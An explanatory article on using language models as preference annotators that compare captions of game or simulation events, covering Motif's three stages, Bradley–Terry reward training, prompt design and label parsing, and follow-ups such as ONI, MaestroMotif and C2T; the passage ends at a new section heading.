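# Language models as preference annotators over pairs of captioned observations

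## Why a language model is asked to compare captions

A preference annotator compares two items and records which better fits some standard. For a long time annotators were usually people, but since 2023 researchers have also used pretrained language models to compare captions, which are short texts that each describe something an artificial agent encountered in a game or simulation. A small neural network learns from many of these judgements to score any single situation, and the agent then trains to reach situations with high scores. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes this form of the method and tests it on the computer game NetHack.

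### Reinforcement learning when the reward is sparse

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a game screen with text and numbers, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training gradually changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less than earlier ones. The agent has only the reward to learn from when working out which actions are good.

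Suppose the agent starts in a small maze that contains a key, a locked door and, behind the door, a goal. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called sparse. An untrained agent wanders more or less at random. When it happens to pick up the key, its reward is 0, the same as for bumping into a wall, so nothing in its experience shows that the key is useful. To get its first reward, it has to pick up the key, carry it to the door, open the door and walk to the goal, all by luck and within one episode. Even then, it has to work out which few of its many actions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

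A language model trained on internet text has absorbed a good deal of common sense, such as the expectation that a key will open something. This knowledge is hard to pass to an agent because the agent works with arrays of symbols and single moves, while the language model works with sentences. A caption connects the two by describing an observation, or an event in it, in a short text that may be empty. If a competent language model is given the captions "you pick up a key" and "you bump into a wall" and asked which looks more like progress towards opening a door, it will choose the key. If that answer can be turned into a reward, the agent gets some reward for picking up the key, before it reaches the goal.

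Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tried this in a grid world with an agent, a key, a door and a goal. The reward they derived from a language model's comparisons singled out the moments when the agent picked up the key and opened the door. An agent trained on that reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time steps needed by a similar agent that received only a reward of 1 at the goal. The paper offers this toy example as a qualitative illustration, but it is easy to see why the reward helps, since it arrives earlier and credit has to be assigned over fewer steps.

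### NetHack

NetHack is a single-player, turn-based dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back out, and survive five very hard final levels to offer it to a god. The game generates new levels each time, so a player rarely meets the same situation twice. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed for reinforcement learning. An agent chooses among 93 actions, of which 16 are movements and 77 are commands such as eating, kicking or praying. It observes the map as a grid of symbols, a row of statistics such as health and hunger, the inventory, and any message at the top of the screen.

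The testbed also supplies task rewards, which come from the environment itself. The in-game score rises fairly often, as the agent kills monsters, picks up gold or goes deeper. Other task rewards are sparse. In the Motif experiments' version of the oracle task, the agent receives 50 for finding one particular character, who lives more than five levels down, and nothing for anything before that. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, lists why agents that learn NetHack from scratch do badly: sparse reward, hard credit assignment, very long games and a great deal of chance. The problem is the same as in the example of the key and the door, but it extends over tens of thousands of turns.

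NetHack also suits the method because the game already prints messages that can serve as captions. They describe good events (a monster dies), bad ones (the hero is starving) and neutral ones (the hero has walked into a wall).

### The three stages of Motif

Motif starts with a dataset of observations from earlier play. The dataset doesn't need to include the players' actions or rewards. Motif draws pairs of observations from it, then proceeds in three stages: annotation, reward training and agent training.

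In annotation, the language model receives the captions of the two observations, together with a prompt that may describe the behaviour wanted, and returns a preference label. Klissarov and colleagues write this as a function from two captions to three possible answers:

LLM : C × C → {1, 2, ∅}

Here C is the set of all captions. The decisive labels, 1 and 2, mean that the first or second caption fits better, respectively. The label ∅ is a refusal to prefer either. In one pair that Klissarov and colleagues print, the first caption is "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and the second is "It's solid stone." The annotator, a 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, returned 1. The method stores the label with the two observations, and half a million such triples make up the training data for the next stage.

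Reward training fits a reward model, a small network r that gives each observation a single number. The labels contain no such numbers, only choices, so the method needs an assumption that connects the two. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The probability of preferring observation o₁ to observation o₂ is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp r(o₁) / [exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(o₁) − r(o₂)]))

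The form on the right shows that the prediction depends only on the difference between the two values, called the reward gap. Suppose the network gives 1.5 to the observation in which the agent picks up a key and −0.5 to the one in which it bumps into a wall. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that the annotator will choose the key is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With a gap of 0, it would be 0.50. Adding 10 to both values would not change the prediction, so the labels determine only the differences between rewards, and the zero point is arbitrary.

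Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the labels. The penalty for each decisive label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to it. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, for a label favouring the key and −ln 0.12, about 2.1, for one favouring the wall, so a surprising label changes the values much more than an expected one. A refusal counts as half a label for each side. Over many pairs, an observation's value rises if its caption keeps winning and falls if it keeps losing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Elo ratings can be used to compare players who have never met, and the reward model can similarly rank two observations that no annotator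 has compared.

During agent training, the reward model's output is processed into an intrinsic reward. The agent's total reward is α₁ times the intrinsic reward plus α₂ times the task reward, so if α₂ is zero, the agent learns only from the reward derived from the comparisons. This stage is ordinary reinforcement learning and no longer uses the language model.

*Motif* collects the language model's preferences first, trains a small network on them, and has the agent use only that network, largely because querying the language model throughout training would take too much computation. The code that Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues released with the paper gives a standard training command of two billion game steps. It lists the time for the largest Llama 2 model to annotate 100,000 pairs as roughly 72 hours on a single V100, an older graphics processor. At that rate, one query per game step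 would take about 1.4 million processor-hours. Fewer queries would be needed in practice, since most NetHack screens carry no message and many messages recur, but the total would probably still be far more than 72 hours.

### Judging events instead of playing

The captions describe what happened to an agent in its environment. They are not answers that the language model gave to a user, and the model did not choose the actions that led to them. In NetHack, the game program wrote the text and an earlier agent played the game. A refusal here is one of three permitted answers to a question about two events, and is unrelated to a chat assistant declining a harmful request.

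Klissarov and colleagues ask the language model to compare captions rather than play the game, based on an old observation about computation that evaluating is often easier than generating. To play NetHack, a model needs the whole screen in a form it can read, an understanding of 93 actions and their effects, and a coherent plan over thousands of turns. It needs only a coarse, one-sentence description of each event to judge that opening a door is better than walking into a wall. Because the annotator doesn't need to understand the action space, the actions could just as well be a robot arm's continuous motor commands, which hardly anyone could write out usefully as text.

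A 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues gives some evidence that a language model can provide a useful reward even with a limited understanding of what its actions do. They had GPT-4o choose actions directly in four settings (web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot control) and compared it with agents trained on the preferences of smaller open models. GPT-4o performed comparably only on the web pages, where actions are close to ordinary language. To test whether it failed to predict the effects of actions, they gave it an observation and an action and asked it to pick the true next observation over a random one. In a second test, it had to pick the action that led from one observation to the next. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the model did relatively poorly on both tests.

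This result supports a division of labour in which the language model judges which states are worth reaching and reinforcement learning finds out how to reach them. It does not quite establish that judging is the easier task for the language model. The agents in the comparison had practised at length in each environment and GPT-4o had not, so part of the difference must come from practice.

The other half of the case, that language models cannot play NetHack, is weaker than it was. Küttler and colleagues thought in 2020 that winning reliably was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future, and the best language model among early entries on BALROG's results page for the *NetHack Learning Environment*, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged only 1.57 per cent progress. Then Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had won a game on 21 September 2026,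 on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns, using an interface program it had written for itself. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. One win in three attempts falls well short of the ten in a row, with random characters, that Küttler and colleagues require before the game is called solved. Even so, inability to play is no longer a safe reason for asking a language model to judge instead. The remaining reasons are the cost of calling a large model at every step and the many environments whose actions do not translate into text.

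### From human comparisons to captions

Training an agent with a reward model learned from comparisons predates language-model annotators. Christiano and colleagues used human contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. They could also mark a pair as equal or as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a person can recognise at once but could hardly demonstrate by steering the joints. As in Motif, the annotators judged behaviour without acting themselves. Both methods use the Bradley–Terry formula, but Christiano and colleagues add up the reward over all the steps of a clip, while Motif uses the reward for a single observation.

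Christiano and colleagues found comparisons of short clips significantly more helpful than comparisons of individual states, which could count against captions because a NetHack message belongs to a single screen. Messages partly compensate because many of them report a change. For example, "You kill the newt!" covers what a short clip of the fight would have shown, though a message that only names an object on the floor doesn't report any change.

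*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) next replaced human annotators with a language model for judging the harmlessness of chat assistants. The system generates two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, asks a language model in multiple-choice form which is better according to a written principle, and trains a preference model on the answers. About ten principles took the place of human harmlessness labels, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The approach spread largely because it is cheaper than human annotation. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), initial studies suggested that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. In this work the judge is given the full text of the chat responses it compares, whereas a judge comparing captions has only a sparse description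 of each situation.

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to judge the behaviour of agents in games and negotiations. A user describes an objective or gives a few examples of it. After each episode, GPT-3 reads a text account of the outcome and judges whether it met the objective, and a parser converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. In a bargaining game, a single example with a short explanation was enough for accurate rewards. The paper's bargaining and matrix games last only one time step, so the agent is rewarded right after it acts. In the maze, the reward would come only at the end of the episode, and an agent that picked up the key but never found the door would get 0, so the reward would again be sparse. The text of a full NetHack game would also have been too long for the context of the models that Motif used.

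Motif addresses both difficulties by reducing what the model judges to a single event and asking it to compare two of them. The annotator's only information about a situation is therefore its caption. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a related method from 2024, RL-VLM-F, which avoids this limitation by showing a vision-language model pairs of images and a task description. That method is for settings where words leave out too much of what matters.

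## Where the captions come from and which pairs are shown

In Motif, the caption of a NetHack observation is the message at the top of the screen, if there is one. Klissarov and colleagues report that NetHack displays a message on about 10 to 20 per cent of screens, so most captions are empty.

The messages leave out much of what a human player would look at before judging a position. The annotator can infer from "You kill the newt!" that a weak monster is dead, but not how much health the hero has left, how deep in the dungeon the fight took place, whether other monsters are near, or what the hero was doing ten turns earlier. An empty caption gives it no information, so it can't distinguish a hero walking down a corridor from one standing next to a monster that will kill him on the next turn.

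### Two situations with one caption

Motif's reward model gives some of its highest values to the caption "You descend the stairs." Suppose two observations in the dataset have this caption. In A, a hero in full health arrives on the third level of the dungeon. In B, a hero with 2 of his 15 hit points left arrives on the fifth level, where the monsters are too strong for him. A third observation, D, has the caption "You find a hidden door." If the stated behaviour is to reach a high score, a player who could see the whole screen would probably prefer A to D and D to B, because the hero in B is about to die and will score little more.

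The annotator receives the same two texts whether the pair is A and D or B and D. If it picks the stairs both times, its label is right for A and wrong for B, and if it picks the hidden door both times, the reverse is true. If it refuses both times, it makes no mistake but expresses neither preference. A more capable language model would have the same problem, because the texts omit the fact that distinguishes A from B. Pairing A with B doesn't help either, since Motif records ∅ for identical captions without querying the annotator.

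Showing the annotator the whole screen would not be enough to fix this, because Motif's reward model also takes only the message as input and so has to give A and B the same value. Suppose the annotator labelled every pair correctly, and 90 per cent of arrivals by the stairs were safe, like A. The annotator would then prefer the stairs in 90 per cent of comparisons with the hidden door. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits this share is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 in favour of the stairs. The agent would therefore receive more reward for descending with 2 hit points than for finding a hidden door, even though every label was correct.

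The agent itself receives the full observation, and death ends the episode and all further reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can still teach the agent some caution on the stairs. This correction only works for facts that affect how much reward the agent can collect later.

### How Motif drew its pairs

To collect captions, Klissarov and colleagues trained a standard NetHack agent to maximise the game score for one billion steps. They recorded 100 episodes every 100 million steps and repeated this with 10 random seeds, which gave about 10,000 episodes ranging from clumsy early play to fairly competent later play. They drew Motif's half a million pairs at random from a starting dataset of about 10 million observations. All their experiments used the same pairs and changed only the labels, so differences between agents trained with different prompts can't come from the choice of pairs.

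In roughly 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, the two captions were identical, for instance because both were empty. Recording ∅ for these pairs saves a query and otherwise has no effect on Motif's reward model. The model computes its value from the text alone, so it gives identical captions the same value whatever its weights are.

The figure of 5 to 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with the number of blank screens. If 80 per cent of screens are blank, both captions in a random pair will be empty 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and if 90 per cent are blank, this rises to 81 per cent. For only 10 per cent of pairs to be identical, at most about a third of the captions can be empty, since the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32. Klissarov and colleagues don't explain the difference, but presumably some step between recording the episodes and drawing the pairs removed many of the blank screens.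 This matters for repeating the method, because the share of blank screens determines how many of the 500,000 pairs are useful for training the reward model.

### How much data and how good the play has to be

Klissarov and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on the quality and variety of the recorded play. Each observation comes from an episode with a known score, so they could discard pairs by score. They then retrained the reward model on the remaining pairs and trained new agents on a combination of intrinsic and task reward.

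To lower the level of play, they set a maximum score of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points and removed every pair with an observation from an episode that scored higher. To reduce the variety, they removed every pair with an observation from the top or bottom 5, 15, 25 or 35 per cent of the score distribution. Performance dropped only slightly with a maximum of 700 points or a cut of 25 per cent from each end, which left around 100,000 pairs. It collapsed with a maximum of 400 points or a cut of 35 per cent, which left only a few tens of thousands.

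The test of variety also reduces the number of pairs, because a pair is kept only if both of its observations are. Cutting 25 per cent from each end leaves half the observations and about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Cutting 35 per cent leaves 30 per cent of the observations and 9 per cent of the pairs, or 45,000. The collapse could therefore come from the narrow range of episodes or from having too few pairs. Training on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the full set would help to tell which, but Klissarov and colleagues report no such run.

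The limits on score show that the annotator doesn't need captions from expert play. Agents trained with Motif sometimes doubled the performance of the agent that had collected the data. This makes sense because a poor player also opens doors and kills newts, and the annotator judges each event without knowing who caused it. But a poor player never reaches the deeper levels, so the reward model has to extrapolate to any message that appears only there.

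### Annotating the agent's own experience

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) object to how Motif obtains its captions. The recorded agents had learned from the game score, a fairly dense reward, but people usually want a reward from a language model because they have no dense reward. Collecting the data also took an extra billion game steps. Their system, ONI, needs no prior dataset. It annotates captions that the agent encounters during training and trains the reward model at the same time.

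The game runs much faster than the language model. Zheng and colleagues ran 480 copies of NetHack at once, which produced about 32,000 steps per second on a machine with one A100 graphics processor. ONI puts the language model on a separate machine, and the agent never waits for it. The reward model trains on whatever labels have arrived so far. This setup kept 80 to 95 per cent of the original speed.

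ONI used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on one A100 to label about 810,000 captions, one at a time, in a run of two billion steps that took 19 to 20 hours. That is about 0.04 per cent of observations. On a V100, the share was 0.02 per cent or less. The version of ONI that compares pairs, as Motif does, has a lower throughput.

Labelling so few observations seems to have done little harm, as ONI's agents matched Motif's or came close on most tasks. Giving the language model four V100s instead of one produced many more annotations but no significant change in performance, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that many of the labels were redundant. When they kept only one label in a hundred, a small network trained on labels for single captions performed about as well as before, but a version that looked up stored labels did much worse. The lookup version gives no reward for an unlabelled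 caption, whereas a network that has learned from "You kill the newt!" can give a sensible value to "You kill the gecko!". Together with Motif's results at 100,000 pairs, this suggests that the number of labels does not usually limit the method.

How often each caption appears among the pairs seems to matter more. The version of ONI that compares pairs keeps a list of captions and draws both members of each pair from it at random. Zheng and colleagues tried two ways of building the list. In one, they added a caption every time the agent met it, so common captions appeared many times. In the other, they added a caption only if it was not already on the list. Agents trained with the second list failed to learn, even though removing duplicates seems to make better use of the annotator. That list stopped growing at about 70,000 captions, and a pair drawn from it would hardly ever contain the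 same text twice.

Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that the annotator is shown the agent's most common captions too rarely, above all the blank message. On a list of 70,000 different captions, the blank message is a single entry, so only about one pair in 35,000 contains it, or about 14 in half a million. This leaves the reward model with almost no evidence about the value of the blank message. If the list keeps duplicates and 80 per cent of its entries are blank, 96 per cent of pairs contain at least one blank message.

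The way ONI processes the reward could make this worse. It subtracts the reward model's average output over the agent's experience and rewards only what lies above that average. Most of that experience consists of blank messages, so their value largely determines the average. If the model overestimates that value, useful messages can fall below the average and earn nothing, while an underestimate lets almost any message earn a reward, including "It's solid stone." In this version, the reward model also takes the game state as input, so it has to learn that a blank message is worth little in many different states. This would explain how too few blank messages could stop an agent from learning, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it.

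Undersampling may not fully explain the problem, because ONI also queries each caption only once when it labels captions one at a time, and those agents learn well. The difference may be that a label of "unhelpful" gives the network direct information about a caption's value, while a comparison only ranks the caption against one other, so estimating its value takes many comparisons.

Keeping duplicates is wasteful, though. With 80 per cent of screens blank, 64 per cent of random pairs are two blank messages, 32 per cent pair a blank message with text, and only 4 per cent compare two texts. Zheng and colleagues call this a simple strategy and suggest choosing pairs by how uncertain the reward model is.

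### Adding statistics and history to the caption

Better sampling can't recover information missing from the caption. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, ran into this limit when they used Motif to train separate skills. A skill is a policy for one kind of behaviour, together with rules for when it can start and when it should stop. They described five skills for NetHack. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. The annotator labels pairs separately for each skill, and each set of labels trains its own reward function. Another language model writes the program that decides which skill to use.

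In early experiments, the messages alone gave too little context for such specific rewards. They had been enough for Motif because opening doors and killing monsters help with almost any general idea of progress, so the annotator can make reasonable guesses without knowing much about the situation. To reward the Ascender, the annotator has to know whether the hero has just moved up a level, and a message like "The door opens." doesn't show whether the hero is heading up or down.

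Klissarov and colleagues therefore added two of the player's statistics, the dungeon level and the experience level. They also gave the annotator the difference between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier. The reward functions received the same differences, so they too could distinguish situations that share a message. Some observations came from recordings of human games, which contain more kinds of situations than the agents' own play.

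Their example of why history matters is the status "hungry". A hero may be hungry because he was full some time ago and hasn't eaten since, or because he was fainting from hunger and has just found a little food. A sensible annotator would judge these cases differently, but the current status is the same in both. Comparing it with an earlier state shows whether the hero is getting worse or recovering. This recovers some of the information that Christiano and colleagues' human annotators got from video clips.

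Removing the player's statistics cut MaestroMotif's performance to almost 30 per cent of its full level. Performance was similarly low when the annotator saw the statistics but not how they had changed. Klissarov and colleagues also needed the human games to reach full performance.

The complete system did far better than Motif on tasks that require reaching a particular place. Without any training on these tasks, it reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46 per cent of attempts and the Oracle's level in 29 per cent. Motif agents trained specifically for them managed 9 and 2 per cent. Much of this lead must come from dividing the work into skills and using a program to choose between them. The tests that remove parts of the caption are better evidence that richer captions help, because they keep the skills and change only the information available to the annotator.

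### Writing captions from numbers

Unlike NetHack, most simulators supply only numbers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote their own captions to apply the method to traffic lights in *C2T*. They used CityFlow, a traffic simulator in which one agent controls the lights at each intersection and the cars follow the simulator's rules. Designers usually reward such agents for reducing queues, delays or "pressure", which is the number of vehicles entering an intersection minus the number leaving it. Chen and colleagues argue that these rewards neglect safety and smooth flow, and they add a reward based on a language model's judgement of good traffic.

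A program turns each traffic state into a caption by filling in a fixed list of fields with their units:

- the current phase of the lights and how long it has lasted
- the queue and pressure on each approach
- the average delay and the throughput
- a percentile of the time to collision, a count of harsh braking and a flag for red-light risk
- the speed and acceleration of the vehicle nearest the stop line, and its distance from the line

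The same state always produces the same caption, and two states share a caption only if they agree in every listed field. This removes most of the ambiguity in a message like "You descend the stairs", though two states with the same caption can still differ in something the list omits, such as an ambulance in the queue.

Chen and colleagues don't draw their pairs uniformly. The probability of choosing observations oₐ and o_b is proportional to

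α · Δcong + β · Δsafety + γ · 1[same intersection and δ₁ ≤ |tₐ − t_b| ≤ δ₂]

Here Δcong combines the gaps in average queue length and delay, and Δsafety combines the gaps in time to collision and harsh braking, both on a standardised scale. The last term is γ if the observations come from the same intersection within a set range of times, and 0 otherwise. If the weights α, β and γ are all 1, a pair taken a short time apart at one intersection, with gaps of 2 in congestion and 1 in safety, has a total of 4. A pair from different intersections with gaps of 0.2 and 0.1 has a total of 0.3, so the rule chooses the first pair about 13 times as often.

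Pairs with a large contrast should be easier to judge, so the rule probably reduces both mistaken labels and refusals, which C2T discards. But it also gives the reward model fewer close comparisons to learn from, and a traffic-light agent often has to choose between options whose results differ only slightly. The last term partly makes up for this by favouring nearby moments at one intersection. The rule also departs from the natural frequency of observations, which mattered a great deal in ONI, but these captions are never blank, so no single caption dominates the agent's experience in the same way. Chen and colleagues' ablations in the main part of the paper don't include a comparison with uniform sampling, so the benefit of favouring high contrast is plausible but untested there.

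During training, the agents receive the usual traffic reward plus the reward model's output, whose weight increases gradually. A safety check switches that output off and applies a penalty when vehicles come too close to colliding, when the vehicle nearest the line brakes or accelerates too hard, or when the red-light flag is on. Compared with the baseline, average travel time fell by about 10 per cent on the Jinan road network, 8 to 9 per cent on Hangzhou's and 7 per cent on New York's, which has 196 intersections. It also fell by about 8 per cent in a test where the rate of arriving traffic quadrupled within five minutes. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward learned from preferences, performance fell nearly to that of agents trained only on the usual reward, so the gain seems to come from the language model's labels.

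They also tested the captions by changing what the reward model receives. The table shows the average travel time and the AUC, which measures how well the reward model predicts the language model's preferences. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Input to the reward model | AUC | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.67 | 64.8 |
| Caption only | 0.73 | 63.1 |
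| Caption and numbers | 0.78 | 61.9 |
| Shuffled fields or no units | 0.60 | 66.1 |
| Full C2T system | 0.78 | 59.3 |

A disordered caption did worse than no caption at all, which supports the use of a fixed format. But the test seems to keep the annotator's labels the same and vary only the reward model's input. If so, it shows that ordered captions help a small network predict the labels, not that they help the language model judge traffic. The full system also has the same AUC as the row for captions and numbers but a shorter travel time, which the figures don't explain. That travel time, 59.3, doesn't match any in the paper's main results, and Chen and colleagues don't name the road network used for this test.

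Another advantage of a fixed format is that captions from different cities have the same fields. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences from Jinan and used it for agents in Hangzhou. These agents had an average travel time of 68.9, compared with 72.5 for agents trained only on the usual reward. The average fell to 67.3 after the researchers added a small set of new preferences (about 1 per cent) for Hangzhou.

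## How the prompt states the desired behaviour and how the answer is read

Whether one caption is better than another depends on what the agent is supposed to do. The language model should prefer "You kill the newt!" to "$ - 5 gold pieces." if the aim is to fight monsters, and the reverse if the aim is to get rich. Klissarov and colleagues therefore put the two captions into a prompt that states the desired behaviour. Within one experiment, only the captions in the prompt change across the half a million pairs. To train an agent for a different behaviour, they replace a sentence or two of the prompt, called the prompt modifier, and have the language model label the pairs again.

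Even a small change to the prompt's wording requires relabelling the pairs, which takes a fair amount of compute. Labelling all 500,000 pairs with the largest Llama 2 model takes around 360 GPU-hours at the rate Klissarov and colleagues give, or 45 hours on a machine with eight V100s. They released the labels for eight combinations of prompt and model size, so anyone can compare the answers to the same pair under two prompts without running a language model.

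### The parts of the prompt

A chat model such as Llama 2 receives a system prompt, which sets its general role, before the user's message. Klissarov and colleagues replaced Llama 2's default system prompt with one that casts the model as a "helpful and honest judge" of play and progress in NetHack. The prompt tells the model to answer truthfully and not to make things up when it doesn't know the answer. They report that this wording helped the model concentrate on the messages it had received, whereas some other prompts led it to describe interactions that had never happened. They give no counts, so this is an informal observation.

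The user's message first introduces two short descriptions of gameplay. The model has to write down what it knows about NetHack and mention the goal of the game before it analyses the descriptions. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so what the model writes about the goal can influence its later verdict.

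This step can only help if the model has something to recall. Klissarov and colleagues checked this by asking two models about NetHack. Llama 2 produced several detailed paragraphs about the dungeon, the Amulet and the game's difficulty. FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model, incorrectly described the game as a first-person shooter. The check helps justify choosing Llama 2, but they did not train an agent on labels collected without the recall step, so the step's own contribution is unknown.

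The modifier comes next. The default, which Klissarov and colleagues used in most experiments, is an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The annotator only receives messages from single screens, so it has to judge which of two messages is a better sign of an agent that plays this way.

The instruction after the modifier is to explain what each description means, "strictly using information from the descriptions (which may be empty)" and the model's knowledge of NetHack, and then to compare the two. "Strictly" seems meant, like the system prompt, to stop the model from inventing details. The remark in brackets presumably stops it from treating a blank caption as an error. The prompt has to allow knowledge of the game because the captions are so short. For example, "The door opens." doesn't show that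 opening doors is useful, so the model has to infer that from its knowledge of the game.

Finally, the model has to say which description is more likely to "make some progress towards the goal", by writing "best_description" followed by 1, 2 or None. The two captions come at the end of the prompt, in labelled fields. It is slightly unclear which goal the final question refers to. By then the model has stated the goal of NetHack, retrieving the Amulet, but the modifier may set a quite different one, such as collecting gold without going down at all.

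Klissarov and colleagues tested only the modifier separately from the other parts. They also reworded the whole prompt, calling the captions "messages", asking the model to comment on its uncertainty, and moving the modifier after the request for an analysis. The rewording did not significantly change the game score, but it changed how agents approached the oracle task. Because all the changes were made at once, this comparison can't show which of them mattered. The reasons for the other parts are sensible but untested.

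### One pair, from captions to label

In one example, Llama 2 compares the description of the staircase and the orcish helm with "It's solid stone." It first writes that the goal of NetHack is to descend through the levels, collect treasure and kill monsters, while avoiding death and reaching the Amulet. This looks like a mixture of the game's actual goal and the examples in the default modifier. It then writes that a staircase suggests the possibility of going deeper and that the helm could help in combat, while the other description gives no information about going deeper, monsters or treasure. The answer ends by choosing description 1 as more likely to lead to progress and giving the label in the required form.

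The reasoning mistakes the staircase for a way down. In NetHack, "There is a staircase up here" means that the hero is standing on stairs that lead up, probably to the level he has just left. The label is still defensible, because stairs and a helm are worth more than a wall, but if the modifier had been about descending, the same misreading could have produced a wrong label. The method doesn't store the reasoning, so the training data contain no record of the error. The winning caption is also the longer one, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

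### Sampling the answer

When a language model generates text, it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The program first divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Klissarov and colleagues set it to 0.1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 changes the odds from 1.5:1 to 1.5¹⁰:1, or about 58:1, and the first token's probability rises to about 0.98.

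They also limit the draw to the 50 highest-scoring tokens and, among these, to the most likely ones that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. If the program applies these limits after the temperature, as is usual, only the first token in the example is left, so the model always chooses it. The choice is random only when the leading tokens are almost equally likely, which for two candidates means a split closer than about 57 to 43.

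The answers are therefore close to repeatable. The two full answers that Klissarov and colleagues print are about different pairs, but their opening paragraphs on the goal of NetHack are identical. Repeatability is useful in an annotator, but it makes doubt hard to detect, because a model that only slightly prefers one caption will return the same label nearly every time, just like a model that is certain. Asking again would add little information about the strength of the preference, so the reward model has to infer it from how each caption compares with many others.

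### Finding the label in the text

The answer is several paragraphs of prose, but reward training needs a single symbol. A program therefore searches the text with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which strings to accept. The pattern ignores case and accepts "best description" with or without the underscore. It then requires 1, 2 or "none", allowing some punctuation and at most one other word in between. Both "The best description is 2" and the exact format in the prompt would count.

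The program would not accept "Description 1 is more likely to lead to progress" as an answer, even though any reader would understand it. The answer about the staircase contains a nearly identical sentence, and the program can read the label only because the model then adds the formal declaration. The pattern also can't distinguish the model's choice from a list of the permitted answers, so if a model repeated the options before choosing, the program could record the wrong label.

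If the search finds nothing, the program continues the same conversation by asking which description is best and repeating the three permitted forms. The conversation still contains the model's analysis, so the model often only needs to restate a conclusion it has already reached. If the second attempt also fails, the program removes the pair from the dataset. If the model instead declines to choose by answering None, the method records ∅ and still uses the pair to train the reward model.

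Klissarov and colleagues report an overall response rate of around 90 per cent for most versions of the prompt. This rate is how often they could extract one of the permitted answers from the text, and None appears to count as an answer. It doesn't measure how many labels were correct, or how often the annotator preferred one of the captions.

A rate of 90 per cent means losing up to 50,000 of the half a million pairs. Losing that many should do little harm, since agents performed almost as well with around 100,000 pairs. It would matter more if the failures were concentrated on particular captions, such as strange or ambiguous ones, because the reward model would then get little training data about them. Klissarov and colleagues don't break the failures down by caption. The losses also mean that two prompts applied to the same half a million pairs produce slightly different training sets,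 because a pair can have a readable answer under one prompt and not the other.

### A prompt that names no goal

Klissarov and colleagues left the modifier empty to find out how much it contributes. They call the result the zero-knowledge prompt. It doesn't specify which behaviour to prefer, but it still identifies the game as NetHack, and the model still has to recall the game's goal. They then trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone and measured the game score.

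Agents trained with the zero-knowledge prompt played well, so the annotator could evidently work out what counts as progress. Adding the default modifier improved the score significantly. The modifier names the score, which is what the experiment measured, and lists three ways of raising it. Part of the gain may therefore come from telling the annotator how its work would be assessed, rather than from correcting a misunderstanding of the game. That is a good use of a prompt for someone who wants a high score, but the result doesn't show that the modifier would make an agent better at NetHack by some other standard.

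NetHack also makes it unusually easy to leave the goal out of the prompt, because a great deal has been written about this old game and many of its messages indicate that something good or bad has happened. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes a test of Motif with no stated task, using a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the annotator. The annotator wrongly inferred that the task was to go somewhere. The reward model then predicted the annotator's preferences on held-out pairs with an accuracy of 50.2 per cent, no better than chance, so the intrinsic reward gave the agent nothing to learn from.

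*What Is Worth Representing?* attributes the earlier success of Motif to signals that are useful whatever the task, such as losing health or gaining resources. It wrongly says that Motif was first demonstrated in Crafter rather than NetHack, but the explanation fits NetHack just as well. However, a wrong guess about the task can't fully explain the failure. If the annotator had held one wrong goal consistently, its preferences would have followed a pattern that the reward model could have learned. An accuracy of 50.2 per cent suggests that the annotator's preferences varied from pair to pair, perhaps because it guessed different destinations, or that they depended on something the reward model couldn't detect.

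### Steering the agent with the modifier

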